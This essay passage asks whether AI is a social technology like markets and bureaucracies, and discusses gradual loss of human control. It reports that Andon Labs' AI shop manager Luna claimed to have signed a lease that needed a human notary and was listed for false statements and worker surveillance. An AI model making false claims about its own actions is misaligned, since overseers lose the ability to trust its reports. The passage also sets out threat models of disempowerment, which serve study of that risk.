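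### Is AI another market or bureaucracy?

In 2025, the political scientist Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, James Evans and Cosma Shalizi, who made the thousand-year estimate for Soviet planning, argued in *Science* that large AI models are cultural and social technologies, comparable to libraries, markets and bureaucracies. Farrell and Shalizi reject the idea that AI is a new kind of being that might take over. Prices summarise what buyers and sellers know, official statistics summarise a country, and a language model summarises an enormous amount of writing. These summaries have no intentions, but they all leave things out, and what they leave out can shift power from some people to others.

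An example is the grading of grain in nineteenth-century Chicago, which the historian William Cronon describes in *Nature's Metropolis* (1991). Grades let merchants trade wheat without inspecting every sack, but they also favoured the owners of the grain elevators, who bought from farmers and could mix what they bought. Suppose top-grade wheat needs a quality score of 80. An elevator owner buys one load that scores 90 at the top-grade price and an equal load that scores 70 at the lower price. The mixture scores 80, so the owner can sell all of it as top grade. The farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how, because the system seemed purely technical.

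Calling AI a social technology is a good answer to people who fear that AI will want to rule. It doesn't answer Kulveit and colleagues, who describe how people could lose control even if AI has no such desire. The farmers lost money because of a grading scheme, much as Marx's weavers lost money because of the price of cloth. To that extent, the social technology view restates the worry in older terms.

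Farrell and Shalizi's doubts about whether AI can replace officials pose a more direct challenge. Governments constantly choose between goals that have no common measure, such as immediate help for the unemployed and spending that might revive the economy later. Calculation can't settle these conflicts, any more than it could set the points for coats and blankets. Statistical models also tend to do well on common cases at the expense of rare ones, while an experienced official may notice that a case is unusual and adapt the rule. Dictators face a further problem because frightened citizens hide the opinions a program would need to predict a revolt. If organisations keep needing people for such reasons, those people keep some power over the organisations.

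A firm may replace its staff with a program that handles rare cases badly if the savings exceed the cost of the mistakes. The firm may also neglect whatever it can't measure, as Christiano feared. Even if human judgment remains essential at the top, a few thousand executives and officials might supply all of it, and their bargaining power wouldn't protect everyone else. Markets and bureaucracies have so far consisted of people, who could refuse to trade or to carry out an order. If AI agents did most of the trading and paperwork, both institutions could continue even if people refused.

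### What AI-run shops can show

AI agents already hire people and run small businesses, at least as experiments. In April 2026 the start-up Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco managed by an AI agent called Luna. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a credit card. Luna chose the stock and decor, advertised for staff and hired two people, but failed to schedule anyone for opening day, as SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reported.

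After four months the shop had three employees and was down 62,000 dollars, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Luna had approved every request for time off, even when this forced the shop to close, and had excused all 27 late arrivals. Luna later dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of the attendance policy it had written (Stan, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, 2026). The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists the shop in its database of AI incidents, citing false statements and surveillance of workers (*AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions*, 2026).

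Luna has some real authority over the staff, although one employee told the *New York Times* that she has to "boss the boss". Andon Labs keeps the formal authority. It employs and pays the workers, reads Luna's messages and can step in when it wants. The law also required a person for some steps. Luna claimed to have signed the lease, but PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* noted that this needed a human notary.

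The shop's losses show that Luna couldn't yet outcompete a human shopkeeper, but they are weak evidence about future agents, because Luna started on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and newer models are more capable. A second Andon Labs agent runs a café in Stockholm, where business boomed within two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Two good weeks don't prove much either, since a café run by AI attracts curious visitors. Fortune (2026) reported that Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson expects AI-first companies without human staff to eventually undercut existing firms. The San Francisco experiment leaves out this kind of competition, which drives Kulveit and colleagues' mechanism, because the shop's founders don't expect it to make much money and plan to keep it open for the full three years.

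Even a profitable shop wouldn't show that people had lost control, because its owner could still sell it or dismiss the agent. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that AI agents act through special corporations, which can have human owners. The paper considers the objection that this would speed up gradual disempowerment, and replies that the returns from automation will go somewhere in any case and that the remaining dangers need political remedies. That is reasonable as far as liability goes, but it leaves open who would own the corporations, and ownership made most of the difference on the island.

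People could also lose influence even if every business run entirely by AI failed. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against independent agents. If such teams win customers while their human members mostly accept what the assistant suggests, as the loan supervisor did on her busy day, people could lose influence even though every decision still has a person's name on it.

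Stock markets provide larger-scale evidence, from programs much simpler than Luna. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped push American share prices down by more than 5% within minutes. An exchange's software then paused trading in an important contract for five seconds, and prices soon recovered. The exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. People kept control because they had set up the automatic pause beforehand and had the legal power to cancel trades. Decisions in an economy of AI agents would be much harder to reverse, because nobody can cancel a year of hiring, construction and factory closures.

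Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking whether people are losing control by measuring AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. It would also be necessary to measure how often people reverse such decisions and what they lose by doing so. An agent that spent a billion dollars a year, but whose owner could replace it overnight, would be less worrying than one that spent a tenth as much on a town's only food supply.
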